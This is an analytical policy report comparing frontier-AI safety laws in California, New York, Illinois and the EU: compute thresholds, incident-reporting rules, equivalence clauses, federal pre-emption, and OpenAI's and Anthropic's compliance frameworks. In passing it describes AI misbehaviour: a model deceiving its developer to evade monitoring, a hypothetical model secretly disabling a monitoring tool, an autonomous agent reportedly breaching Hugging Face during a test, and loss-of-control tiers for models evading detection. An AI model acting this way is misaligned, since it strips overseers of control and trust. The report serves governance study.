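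By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, including their use of training compute. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two but poorly on the third, because the transparency reports that the states require don't have to include it and outsiders usually have to estimate it.

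The state threshold also leaves less room for judgment than the European one. California classifies general-purpose models by training compute regardless of ability, so a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if its abilities are disappointing, while one trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and alarming abilities is not. Developers have no procedure for getting an exemption. The EU can correct both kinds of mistake, by accepting a provider's arguments or designating a smaller model, but both corrections require judgment. The Commission has to give reasons for each decision and hear the provider before rejecting its arguments, so the process would become slow if many providers contested the presumption at once.

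Any fixed compute line becomes less accurate over time. It becomes too high as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute halved every year, for example, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over three years, and the state line would miss models as capable as those it covers now. The same line can also become too low, because cheaper hardware and bigger budgets let more developers cross it, including many whose models are far behind the best.

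The purpose of the line determines which error matters more. The EU's category is for models that match the most advanced ones, and the Commission expects the required level of capability to rise over time, so the main problem there is that 10^25 includes too many models. If the purpose is to prevent a fixed amount of harm, such as the 50 deaths or serious injuries in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, the main problem is that dangerous models can fall below the line. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

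### Pressure to raise the European line

The AI Act requires the Commission to change the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold. They wanted to reduce the burden on local firms, which is a different reason from the one in the Act. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who helped chair the drafting of the code of practice, also supported a revision and a way for providers to rebut the presumption.

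An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably cross the line in the coming months and that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 kept the line at 10^25.

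The state line may face the same pressure later. A law firm's article on Mondaq, published after the Illinois signing in July 2026, put only "a handful" of models above 10^26, which fits CSIS's count of three in May. It also cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These counts are uncertain because they depend on outside estimates of compute, and a 30% error can move a model across the line. The current number is probably higher than three, because developers have released several large models since May.

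Raising the European line to 10^26 would give all four laws the same trigger and spare the Commission many notifications. By CSIS's figures, it would have removed the presumption for most of the known models above 10^25. A smaller increase to, say, 3 × 10^25 would remove it for fewer models, but the Commission would probably have to raise the line again within a few years. It could instead keep a low line for notification and use capability tests to decide which models need the full set of duties. That would be closer to Koessler and colleagues' recommendation to use compute as a first filter, but providers would no longer know all their duties before training.

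## Laws that settle which standard counts: equivalence clauses and federal pre-emption

When several laws apply to a developer, a legislature can settle in advance which one the developer must follow. In an equivalence clause, a state accepts compliance with a federal standard in place of its own. Congress can also pre-empt state law, which displaces it whether or not the states agree. If neither applies, the developer must comply with all of the laws. Section 1424 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes New York's duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, so complying with another law doesn't excuse a developer from complying with New York's.

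### Equivalence clauses

The California, New York and Illinois laws all have an equivalence clause. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes the steps they share:

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's.
2. A developer declares to the agency that it intends to follow the federal standard.
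3. The state then treats the developer as meeting the corresponding state duties, to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it breaches the federal standard, it also breaches state law.

The third step can leave a developer worse off. Suppose New York designates a federal standard that requires incident reports within 48 hours. A developer that has declared its reliance on that standard and reports after 60 hours has broken New York law, even though New York's own deadline is 72 hours. The clauses can also make voluntary federal guidance binding. If a state designates a guidance document and a developer declares that it will follow it, the state can penalise the developer for not following it, even if no federal agency can.

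California's equivalence clause, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, applies only to reports of critical safety incidents, and so does New York's. In both states, a large developer that relied on a federal standard would still have to publish a safety framework under state law. New York also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each incident report when it files the report with federal authorities.

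The Illinois act has a broader clause with more conditions. The federal standard must also address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act's, and it must require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that meets such a standard counts as complying with the whole act, including its duties on safety frameworks and audits. The qualification "to the extent" leaves some doubt about whether this covers duties with no federal counterpart, such as the annual disclosure statement that large developers must file with Illinois.

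The Illinois agency "shall" designate a standard that meets the conditions, while the agencies in California and New York "may" do so. If Congress passed a suitable law, Illinois officials would have to designate it, but Californian officials could decline. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes compliance with an equivalent federal law as automatically satisfying the Illinois act. But the agency must first designate the federal law, and the developer must declare that it will rely on that law.

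No state appears to have designated a standard yet. Morrison Foerster still treated designation as a future event in September 2026, and the New York and Illinois reporting duties don't begin until January 2027. States also have little to designate. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, wrote in November that the mandatory federal proposals had not become law.

None of the three clauses lets a developer rely on European rules. A different Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), did in the version a senator introduced in February. That version would shield developers from some liability if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and they could meet the publication requirement by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements.

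### Incident reports as an example

An agency that wants to designate a federal reporting standard has to compare the standard's deadline and definition of an incident with the state's. The deadlines are easier to compare, but they still depend on when each reporting period starts.

| State | Deadline | Clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | discovers the incident |
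| New York | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has |
| Illinois | 72 hours | has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes California's law as requiring a report only when an incident has definitely occurred. Suppose engineers find strong signs of an incident at noon on 1 March and confirm it on 11 March. The New York and Illinois reports are due by noon on 4 March, and California's is due on 26 March. The developer can meet every deadline by filing with all three states by noon on 4 March. A developer that has discovered an incident also reasonably believes it occurred, so California's deadline can't fall before the other two.

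Following the shorter deadline leads to more false alarms. If the investigation finds on 11 March that nothing reportable happened, the developer will have told California about an incident that California's law didn't require it to report. All three laws let developers file amended reports, which makes a false alarm less of a problem. The laws also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

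New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, with four categories:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception doesn't count.

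California's law has the same structure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law's definitions as close to those in the other two. For these three states, the shortest deadline therefore largely determines which standard to use.

A federal standard could use a different definition. Suppose Congress required reports within 48 hours, but only of incidents that killed or injured someone. The deadline would be shorter than New York's, but the standard would cover fewer kinds of incidents. A developer that caught its model secretly disabling a monitoring tool might have to tell New York within 72 hours but would have nothing to report to the federal government. If New York designated the federal standard, the developer could argue that it no longer had to report the deception. New York's office would have to compare the categories one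 by one to notice this gap, and the statute has no rule for weighing a shorter deadline against a missing category.

The AI Kill Switch Act shows how much can depend on the definition. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. The state laws have no general exception for testing, but they would cover such a breach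 only if it caused injury or catastrophic harm, or if the model had deceived its own developer in the way described above.

Definitions can also take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

### A federal minimum or a federal limit

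Congress can pre-empt state law in two ways. It can set a federal minimum, often called a floor, which displaces weaker state rules but lets states go further. Or it can set a rule that displaces stricter state rules as well, often called a ceiling. With a federal reporting deadline of 15 days, the results would be:

| State deadline | Binding deadline under a federal minimum | Binding deadline if stricter state rules are barred |
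|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 15 days |

If federal law sets only a minimum, the strictest rule still applies, so the developer follows whichever deadline is shorter. If Congress bars stricter state rules, the federal deadline replaces the state one, but only for the subjects the federal law covers and only inside the United States. A developer that sells in Europe would still have to deal with the European threshold of 10^25 operations.

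Equivalence clauses are useful mainly when federal law sets a minimum and leaves state duties in place. If Congress has displaced the state duty, the developer doesn't need to substitute a federal standard for it. Under a federal minimum, the developer might owe similar reports to four governments, and designating the federal standard as equivalent could reduce these to one report, with a copy to New York. But if the federal deadline were 15 days, New York could hardly designate it as equivalent to its own 72-hour deadline, and the developer would still have to meet the shorter one.

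A federal minimum also requires someone to decide which state laws are stricter. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this question about the phrase "more protective" in a current proposal. A state law with a short deadline and a narrow definition might be more protective than the federal law in one respect and less in another. A court that compared whole laws would keep or discard the state law entirely. A court that compared them clause by clause could combine the state deadline with the federal definition, creating a rule that neither legislature had chosen.

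Courts can also find that a federal law displaces a state law even if Congress never mentioned pre-emption, for example because the two laws conflict. Lawyers call this implied pre-emption. Morrison Foerster argues that equivalence clauses make that finding less likely because they give state officials a way to reduce conflicts with federal law.

### The federal proposals of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. For three years, it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). States could still have regulated models at or after deployment, and laws that apply to everyone would have remained in force. Trahan's office described the frontier AI laws of California, New York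 and Illinois as "federalized" under the draft. Critics replied that this was hard to distinguish from abolishing them (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

By displacing the state laws, the draft would have given developers more time to report incidents but subjected them to more audits. Tech Times gives the draft's reporting deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15-day deadline matches California's but is five times as long as those of New York and Illinois. The draft also required large developers to undergo an audit every six months, while Illinois will require one a year and California and New York require none.

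The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), this bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. California could then probably not add an audit requirement like Illinois's. Because Section 9(b) refers to AI developers in general, it might also stop a state from lowering its compute threshold to 10^25, even though the federal bill wouldn't cover the additional models.

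On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would set a federal minimum. State laws more protective than the federal law would stay in force, so New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal deadline were longer. A lower state compute threshold might also stay in force. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it is unclear how the revised bill would define "more protective".

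The change fits the new politics of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post that month, would reject a bill that stops states from going further than federal law. He is drafting his own bill, which would set a federal minimum.

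Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls OpenAI's strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard in practice, and Congress then builds on them. He lists three core elements: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the last step of OpenAI's June blueprint more bluntly, as writing the state laws into federal law and then pre-empting the states. The three states already share their compute and revenue thresholds, so a federal law that copied these would change little at first. Its main effect would be to prevent states from changing the thresholds later.

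The institute worries mainly about timing, because Congress can displace state laws as soon as it passes a bill, but the tests, definitions and certified auditors that the blueprint relies on don't exist yet. For example, if pre-emption took effect in 2027 and the first federal auditors were ready in 2029, developers would escape the Illinois audit due in 2028 without facing a federal one. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is working.

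Anthropic published a federal framework in June and was circulating its own bill in Congress by October. According to the institute, the framework differs from OpenAI's blueprint in what happens when a model fails its tests. Under OpenAI's plan, a federal centre must evaluate the most capable models before release but can't block them, and a developer may release a model if the centre misses its deadline. Anthropic proposed a system like the one for aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release. For a developer deciding which threshold is binding, a federal test that can stop a release would probably matter more than any reporting duty in state law.

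### The case for uniformity and the case for state rules

Supporters of a single national rule emphasise the cost of following many different laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argued on a December panel that companies need a consistent standard across all 50 states. He gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). These requirements pull in opposite directions, so neither is stricter than the other.

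Schruers's example isn't about frontier models, however, and the three frontier laws, which share a template, conflict much less. The CCIA's figures have the same limitation because they cover state AI laws in general. Its chief economist estimated that federal pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster AI adoption. This estimate depends on his assumptions about adoption and productivity. The association also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but very few of them set thresholds for frontier models.

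Lehane's argument applies more directly to frontier models. He thinks states shouldn't have to manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems. That is a good reason for the federal government to run the tests, but a weaker reason to stop a state from requiring an incident report within 72 hours, since that takes no classified knowledge.

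Supporters of state rules reply that Congress has not acted, a point Illinois governor JB Pritzker made when he signed his state's law, as the Daily Herald reported. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, told the December panel that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. CSIS finds some evidence for this so far, since the most demanding state bills failed while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. The surviving laws therefore partly reflect what companies would tolerate, which makes them a doubtful upper limit for the whole country.

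Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) similarly objects to copying California's law. The advocacy group wants a federal law to require reasonable safeguards, forbid the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, and let agencies set and enforce standards. It also says California's law is hard to update.

Any plan that freezes state law has a serious problem, because thresholds would be hard to update. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the proposed three-year pre-emption. Better algorithms would keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability during those three years. States could not lower their thresholds in response, so any update would have to come from Congress or a federal agency.

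Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, proposed a compromise at the same panel. Congress would match the strongest state protections nationally, and courts would resolve any remaining direct conflicts. Based on the three frontier laws, the national standard would be close to the Illinois act, which has both the 72-hour deadline and the annual audit. Companies would get the consistent standard that Schruers asks for, set at the level of the strictest state, and states could still add to it if they later found it too weak.

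## One document for several laws: OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

The equivalence clauses in US state laws don't cover European rules, so a company that operates in both California and the EU has to satisfy both. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to try to do so with one document. It serves as the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires from large developers. It is also the public summary of the framework that companies must write if they sign the EU code of practice.

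One document can cover both California's and the EU's rules because their requirements are similar. CSIS found that US and international rules generally require a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation. But California and the EU define the relevant risks differently, so OpenAI had to combine their definitions.

The document names only California and the EU. New York uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could probably reuse most of the text for New York. It might have to add detail, because New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle matters such as thresholds and safeguards, and California's law doesn't include that phrase.

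### How OpenAI merged the definitions

OpenAI uses the EU AI Act's term "systemic risk" for both that law's systemic risks and the catastrophic risks of California's SB 53. Its definition covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm. These include the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident, which are the thresholds in SB 53.

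California's SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, while OpenAI's number covers only deaths, so an attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 60 would exceed California's number but not OpenAI's. OpenAI was probably simplifying the definition rather than trying to narrow it, since the California Legislature's own analysis of the bill also mentions only deaths. The difference may not matter in practice, because OpenAI adopts California's legal concept separately and the word "including" makes the numbers examples of severe harm rather than a minimum.

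OpenAI's list of risks comes mainly from the EU code. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires companies to always assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI lists the same four. SB 53 has no category for manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election.

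OpenAI's entry on loss of control combines both laws. It covers the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, which comes from the EU code, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, which comes from SB 53.

### Three tiers of capability

OpenAI defines three tiers for each risk except manipulation. In shortened form, they are:

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
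|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known attack methods | Lets small organisations scale up their attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
| CBRN weapons | Gives little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human help |
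| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks at less than expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks and reliably evades several methods of detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control |

OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing before release. It also calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for risks from AI self-improvement. The more settled tiers therefore cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement, the same subjects OpenAI rated for GPT-6 Astra under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI seems less sure how to set thresholds for the other risks the laws cover.

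The missing manipulation tiers may be a problem under the EU code. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that companies must define measurable tiers in advance. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), an adaptable sample for developers, allows alternatives to tiers only for risks outside the code's four main ones. OpenAI's fuller framework may contain a manipulation tier that the public summary omits. But such a tier is evidently hard to write, because METR left it blank in the August 2025 version of its sample.

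In Tier 2 of its weapons tiers, OpenAI compares the help a novice gets with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline prevents risk from growing gradually, as it can when the comparison is with the newest models. SB 53 has a similar protection. It excludes risks from information that people can find in similar form elsewhere, unless the only other source is another foundation model.

The document is less specific about what happens when a model reaches a tier. OpenAI won't deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it doesn't define those levels or list the safeguards each tier requires. A Tier 3 capability therefore has no fixed consequence, so it isn't a bright line. OpenAI sets test scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a tier, then considers other evidence, such as outside evaluations, and makes "a holistic judgment".

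### Which definition of catastrophe is strictest

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with a definition of "critical harm", then signed amendments in March 2026 that replaced it with California's definition of "catastrophic risk". The EU AI Act defines systemic risk in Article 3.

| Element | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | RAISE Act as first signed | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
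| People | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | Death or serious injury of 100 or more | No number |
| Money | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss, not counting lost share value | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | No figure |
| Single incident | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Model's role | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading control | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon; or a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence without meaningful human intervention | Any risk specific to the most advanced capabilities |
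| Kinds of harm | Death, injury and property loss | Death, injury and financial or property loss | Also harm to public health, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |

If "strictest" means covering the most cases, the EU's definition is strictest on the number of victims, the amount of damage and the kinds of harm. It sets no minimum for victims or damage. Of the two US definitions, California's is stricter on casualties, because an attack with 70 victims would count under SB 53 but not under New York's original text.

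New York's original text was stricter than California's in other ways. It covered a wider range of autonomous crimes, and it didn't exclude lost share value. If a model manipulated a stock market and wiped $5 billion off share prices without damaging anything else, none of that loss would count towards SB 53's $1 billion threshold. New York's original wording, "rights in money or property", might have covered it. But when another person caused the harm, the developer would have been responsible only if that person's conduct was foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented it.

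The EU definition also has limits. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities and able to spread "at scale across the value chain", through the many products and services built on a model. A single poisoning carried out with a model's help doesn't obviously fit that description. The code reduces this doubt by including CBRN risks among the four that companies must always assess. The definition also sets no numerical threshold, so a company and the European Commission could disagree about whether a risk of 20 deaths is significant enough.

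The amendments therefore made New York's definition stricter on casualties but looser on other elements. Perhaps the most important loosening was a new requirement that the harm come from a single incident. If criminals used a model in 300 separate ransomware attacks that cost $5 million each, the total would be $1.5 billion, but each attack would cause only 0.5% of the damage that California's definition requires. Under New York's original text, the total could have counted. The same problem arises if 60 poisoners each kill one person.

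A prosecutor could argue that a coordinated campaign is one incident, because SB 53 doesn't define "incident". That argument would be much weaker for crimes committed by 300 people who have never met.

The requirement can also exclude the larger of two expected losses. A 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster has an expected cost of $20 million a year. That is far less than the $1.5 billion from the ransomware attacks, but only the disaster is large enough to count. One defence of the requirement is that companies and governments can see frequent harms early and have time to respond, while a single disaster may leave them no time.

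OpenAI's tiers partly fill this gap. A model reaches Tier 2 in cybersecurity if it lets small organisations scale up their attacks, even if no single attack comes close to $1 billion in damage.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate policies

OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework alongside the Frontier Governance Framework. It wants the Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing severe risks and to change with OpenAI's practices, so the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. The Preparedness Framework also doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. If OpenAI trained a model with 5 × 10^24 operations that turned out to be unusually good at hacking, the Frontier Governance Framework wouldn't cover the model unless the European Commission designated it, but OpenAI could still apply the Preparedness Framework.

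Another likely reason, which OpenAI doesn't give, is that the legal document is harder to change. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. OpenAI also presents material changes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance with the EU code.

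Anthropic has a similar arrangement. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and uses it for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains a separate, voluntary document that describes what Anthropic considers best practice, even where this differs from the law. Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses capability tiers in its compliance framework. The framework's summary lists cyberattacks, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. That list fits SB 53, but a company using the same document under the EU code would have to add manipulation.

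### METR's sample framework

METR's sample is more specific than OpenAI's document. METR drew mainly on the EU code, but also on SB 53 and existing company policies, and it marked the source of each passage so that a developer adapting the sample can see which promises each law requires and which are additions.

The November 2025 version sets numerical thresholds for two cyber tiers. A model reaches the lower tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The higher tier uses challenges that would take the expert 40 hours.

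Each tier has its own safeguards. Before making a lower-tier model available, the developer must check the identity of users who want advanced cyber capabilities and monitor for misuse. For a higher-tier model, it must restrict dual-use cyber capabilities to highly vetted users and protect the model's weights from sophisticated state-level attackers. An outsider with the test results could check compliance with these rules much more easily than with rules that relied on OpenAI's phrase "reasonably hardened targets".

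But a measurable threshold isn't necessarily a better indicator of danger. A model might do well on self-contained hacking challenges and still fail against a defended company network. OpenAI's description is closer to the harm people worry about, though people can more easily disagree about whether a model fits it.

Developers also need to check the sample's numbers against each law. METR's CBRN tier covers help with weapons that could kill more than 100 people, while California's definition starts above 50 deaths or serious injuries. A developer that copied the tier would not cover attacks with, say, 70 victims. The gap may be small in practice, since a model that can help kill 70 people can probably help kill 100. METR warns that the sample may not fully comply with either the code or SB 53, and it doesn't believe the sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

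### Does SB 53 reward modest promises?

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its own thresholds for catastrophic risk and to comply with its own framework, but it sets no shared capability threshold. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the amended RAISE Act has a similar rule.

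Suppose two developers each have a model that doubles a criminal's chance of success, an uplift of 2. One has promised extra safeguards at an uplift of 1.5, and the other at 3. If both release their models without the safeguards, only the developer with the stricter promise has broken its framework, although the models are equally dangerous. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to publish a threshold of 3 and keep 1.5 as an internal target.

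Under New York's original law, both releases would have had to meet the same standard. The law prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. "Unreasonable" is vague, but a developer couldn't have loosened the standard by rewriting its own policy. The amendments removed this prohibition, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

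OpenAI and Anthropic fit the argument only partly. Both keep a separate policy for practices that go beyond the law, as expected, but both policies are public, so neither company is simply hiding its stricter rules. OpenAI also doesn't appear to have loosened its cyber threshold for the legal document, because Tier 3 has nearly the same wording as the Critical threshold that it applied to Astra. OpenAI's caution is more visible in the consequences of reaching a threshold, which the legal document leaves to a holistic judgment, so a prosecutor would find it hard to prove that the company had broken its promise.

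The voluntary policies may also have legal force. California's SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. A prosecutor could argue that the Preparedness Framework meets this definition, whatever OpenAI calls it. SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it could violate this rule.

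The fine itself gives companies little reason to promise less, because it is small for any company with enough revenue to be subject to it. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably cost them more.

Publicity can also discourage weak promises. Developers have to publish their thresholds, so competitors, researchers and journalists can point out that a threshold of 3 is twice as high as one of 1.5. Americans for Responsible Innovation, although critical of SB 53, agrees that the law lets the public and independent experts criticise company practices. Anthropic says that companies can no longer abandon their commitments quietly. A company can still loosen its threshold, but it has to publish and justify the change.

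This reply is stronger for numbers than for vague descriptions, because critics can easily compare 1.5 with 3 but can't easily show that one company's "meaningful" assistance is a weaker standard than another's. Companies may also redact parts of their frameworks to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they describe what they removed and why. Even critics who can read a threshold can't tell whether the company tested its model properly. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

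Better verification alone could give developers more reason to promise little. When the Illinois audits begin in 2028, a developer that breaks its own rules will be more likely to be caught, which makes strict and precise rules riskier to publish. Regulators could counter this by requiring a minimum level of detail. The EU code already partly does this by requiring measurable tiers, and the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) generally calls for at least state-of-the-art methods. In New York, the new office that enforces the RAISE Act can write rules and consider additional publication requirements, according to Cooley. California still has to decide how detailed its frameworks should be (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). If California required a measured value and a specific safeguard for each tier, developers could still choose lenient thresholds,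 but critics could see how lenient they were.

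## Safety margins in use: Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and the biological thresholds

A developer that has published measurable tiers must still decide how close a model may come to one before the developer acts. The EU code of practice requires a safety margin for this purpose. Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to describe and justify how they will use tiers set in advance to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must be based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached.

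The developer must then apply these criteria with a margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must take into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" of:

- "systemic risk sources", for example because a model's capabilities may improve after the assessment
- "systemic risk assessments", for example because testers may fail to bring out the model's full abilities, or because similar assessments were inaccurate in the past
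- "the effectiveness of safety and security mitigations", for example because users may get around them

Measure 4.1 sets no number, so each developer must calculate its own. Suppose a developer's limit is an uplift of 2. It expects the model to become 20% more helpful before the next assessment, and it thinks the true uplift may be 15% higher than its tests show. It should then act at a measured uplift of 2 / (1.2 × 1.15) = 1.45. Another developer with the same limit might estimate both figures at 5% and act at 1.81.

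Both developers could be complying with the code. Measure 7.2 requires them to give the Commission's AI Office details of their safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. The office can therefore ask why one developer's margin is so much smaller than the other's.

### Acting without proof of a crossing

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that might have crossed a biological threshold. Both companies applied stronger safeguards without establishing whether their models had done so.

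Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May. Under its policy at the time, a model needed a set of safeguards called ASL-3 if it had reached a specified capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was far enough below one. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company had found that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need these safeguards, but it hadn't settled the question for Opus 4.

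Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous content about weapons. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal the very large model weights unnoticed. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

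According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing these protections before it needed them, when Sonnet 3.7 was its newest model, because it expected later models to be more likely to reach the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2025, when it treated GPT-5 as High in biology despite saying it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met that threshold (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm and Critical if it could introduce new ones. High models must have safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

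Anthropic and OpenAI in effect add safeguards unless they can rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 20% success rate on some test, and a model's true rate is probably between 5% and 25%, with a best estimate of 12%. Under this rule, the company would add safeguards because the true rate could be above 20%, even though it would have no proof of a crossing.

The choice also affects how well companies test. If a company needs to add safeguards only after proof that a model has crossed the threshold, a small or careless test helps it avoid them, because such a test will rarely prove anything. A company that must rule out a crossing has a reason to run a better test, since a poor one leaves it with safeguards it may not need.

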